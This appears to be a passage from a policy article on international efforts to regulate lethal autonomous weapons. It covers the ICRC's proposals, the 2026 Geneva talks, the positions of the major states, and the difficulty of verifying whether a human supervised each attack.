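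The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. Since 2021, it has recommended four kinds of limits on other autonomous weapons: the types of target; the duration, area and scale of operation; the situations in which forces use the weapons; and how people supervise and deactivate them. For example, forces might be allowed to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to use the weapons only where no civilians are present.

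The ICRC's proposed rules would clearly allow a ship's anti-missile gun to operate over open sea. They would ban a drone that targeted individual soldiers, however accurate it was. They might allow a munition that spent half an hour searching an empty valley for tanks to attack, but not one that searched for cars and vans, which are not military by nature. In effect, the rules would allow unsupervised attacks mainly where mistakes are least likely to kill civilians, which is also where testing is most informative.

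The ban on targeting people is the hardest part to defend on grounds of safety alone, because a future machine might distinguish an armed fighter from a farmer with a spade better than a frightened 19-year-old could. The ICRC's objection is partly ethical, and better accuracy would not remove it. On the practical side, News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that, without a ban, weapons of this kind could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals.

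### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new protocol. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia or the United States could allow one to be adopted without joining it. But both presumably see some disadvantage in a treaty that others could cite as the standard of decent behaviour.

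A group of government experts has worked on autonomous weapons under the convention since 2017. Its draft wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". Diplomats can accept the phrase because each side can emphasise its own term. Earlier drafts by the group's chair made the phrase more concrete by having states limit a weapon's targets and its time and area of operation. Before the November conference, the experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding.

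States disagree more about binding rules than their votes in the UN General Assembly suggest. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call in one of its committees to negotiate an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But an instrument need not be binding, and fewer countries, about 100, want binding rules soon. About 30 have called for a total ban on lethal autonomous weapons. No single state can block a General Assembly resolution, but these resolutions aren't binding.

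The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

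Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions seem fair, because the group finally has the job of producing a text after more than ten years of discussion, but the states that opposed binding rules in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

Some observers and former military officials therefore want governments to be ready to negotiate outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report. Supporters of the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions did this successfully in 1997 and 2008. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, so a similar treaty on autonomous weapons might put pressure on the main producers without binding them.

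### Why Washington prefers voluntary rules

The United States argued in a 2018 paper, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, that automation can spare civilians. The Congressional Research Service quotes its central claim, that automated identification and engagement can let weapons strike military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". The paper also cited munitions that disarm themselves and robots that can hold fire because no soldier's life is in danger.

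This argument works well against a ban on every autonomous weapon, but it is much weaker against the ICRC's proposal, which would still permit an accurate munition that attacks tanks away from civilians. The American claim is also about what automation *can* do, and an army could use the same software to hit fewer bystanders or to attack ten times as many targets.

Competition is the other main reason. American officials have said they may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if competitors do, and they are unlikely to accept a treaty that they expect Russia or China to reject or break.

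In November 2023 the United States published a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which 58 states had endorsed a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service. These states pledged to give military AI well-defined uses, test it rigorously, train its users against automation bias and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Much of this resembles the Pentagon's 2020 principles, so Washington had to change little. The declaration is not legally binding and sets up no inspections, and neither Russia nor China endorsed it. It may be most useful to allies, who can ask each other how they are keeping their shared promises.

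### Russia, China and Ukraine

Russia has long argued that existing law is enough. Its objections to the rules of procedure led the November conference to cancel some formal sessions, according to diplomats quoted by InfoCom. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relies on *The Guardian*, says that Russia dragged out the talks to prevent tighter restrictions. Russia has an obvious interest in delay because it has probably fielded a drone that can choose its own targets.

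The same report lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one. Ukraine's position is more surprising because it depends heavily on drones and wants them to keep working under jamming. But in most of its known systems a person chooses the target, so many versions of a treaty would restrict it little.

China's position is less strict than it sounds. In 2018 its delegates supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A 2022 Chinese paper described "unacceptable" weapons by five features: they are lethal, act without human intervention throughout their mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways people don't expect. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, hardly any would qualify. The definition would exclude a munition that kills without supervision but has an off switch,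 as well as one whose software stays the same during flight. China could therefore support such a ban without giving up anything an army is likely to want.

### Could anyone check compliance?

Inspectors can count missiles and search factories for chemical weapons. A rule that a person must supervise each attack is much harder to check, because the supervised and unsupervised modes of a drone such as the Altius may differ only in a software setting, which an inspector could not detect by examining the camera, radio and warhead.

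Nobody can supervise a drone in flight if it has no radio, so the parts missing from captured V2Us can be evidence that nobody was in control of them. Finding a radio doesn't prove that someone was, because a drone with a radio may still have flown without supervision.

A government could let inspectors examine the software and record a digital fingerprint, a number that changes if anyone alters the program. On later visits, they could check that stored drones still carried the approved version. But few governments would show a potential enemy how their weapons recognise targets, since the enemy could then learn to deceive the weapons. An update installed after the inspectors had left could also restore the forbidden mode.

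Records of each attack would be more informative. A control station could log who approved a strike and when, and seal the log so that later changes were visible. The government could use the log to defend itself after a disputed attack. But the log would show only that a button had been pressed, which a simple program could do. A government at war may also refuse to hand over any records.

Outside observers would have to rely on clues from the battlefield. If 20 drones hit 20 trucks within ten seconds, one operator could not have considered each attack, but 20 operators could have. If a drone changed targets long after jamming had cut its link, the software probably chose the new target. But to establish that, investigators would need to know when the jamming began and which target the operator had picked.

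Treaty negotiators could regulate what a weapon is able to do rather than the mode it is set to. Any drone with an unsupervised mode would count as autonomous, even if its owners promised never to use that mode. The Pentagon already does something similar when it decides which weapons need senior review. Armies would object that this penalises drones they always supervise, and the rule would not cover a drone that received its unsupervised mode in a wartime update.

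A country that broke a treaty could switch thousands of supervised drones to an unsupervised mode overnight, without warning. But a country that had obeyed the treaty could respond almost as fast if it had already tested that mode. Obeying might therefore be less dangerous than it first appears, although every army would then have a reason to keep the forbidden software ready.

States sometimes accept rules without inspections to check compliance. The convention's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and armies do not appear to have made such lasers a normal weapon. But armies had little use for these lasers. They want autonomous weapons much more, so the temptation to cheat would be stronger.

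A statute is easier to check than a treaty, because American auditors can get security clearances and demand records that no foreign inspector would see. Suppose a force made 1,000 attacks with drones approved only for supervised use, and 20 of those attacks were unsupervised. Auditors who examined 100 random attacks would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20. They would recognise it only if the records were accurate, but they could check that the records were complete by comparing them with the number of munitions issued. If 1,000 munitions had left the depot and the logs accounted for 960, the force would have to explain the other 40.
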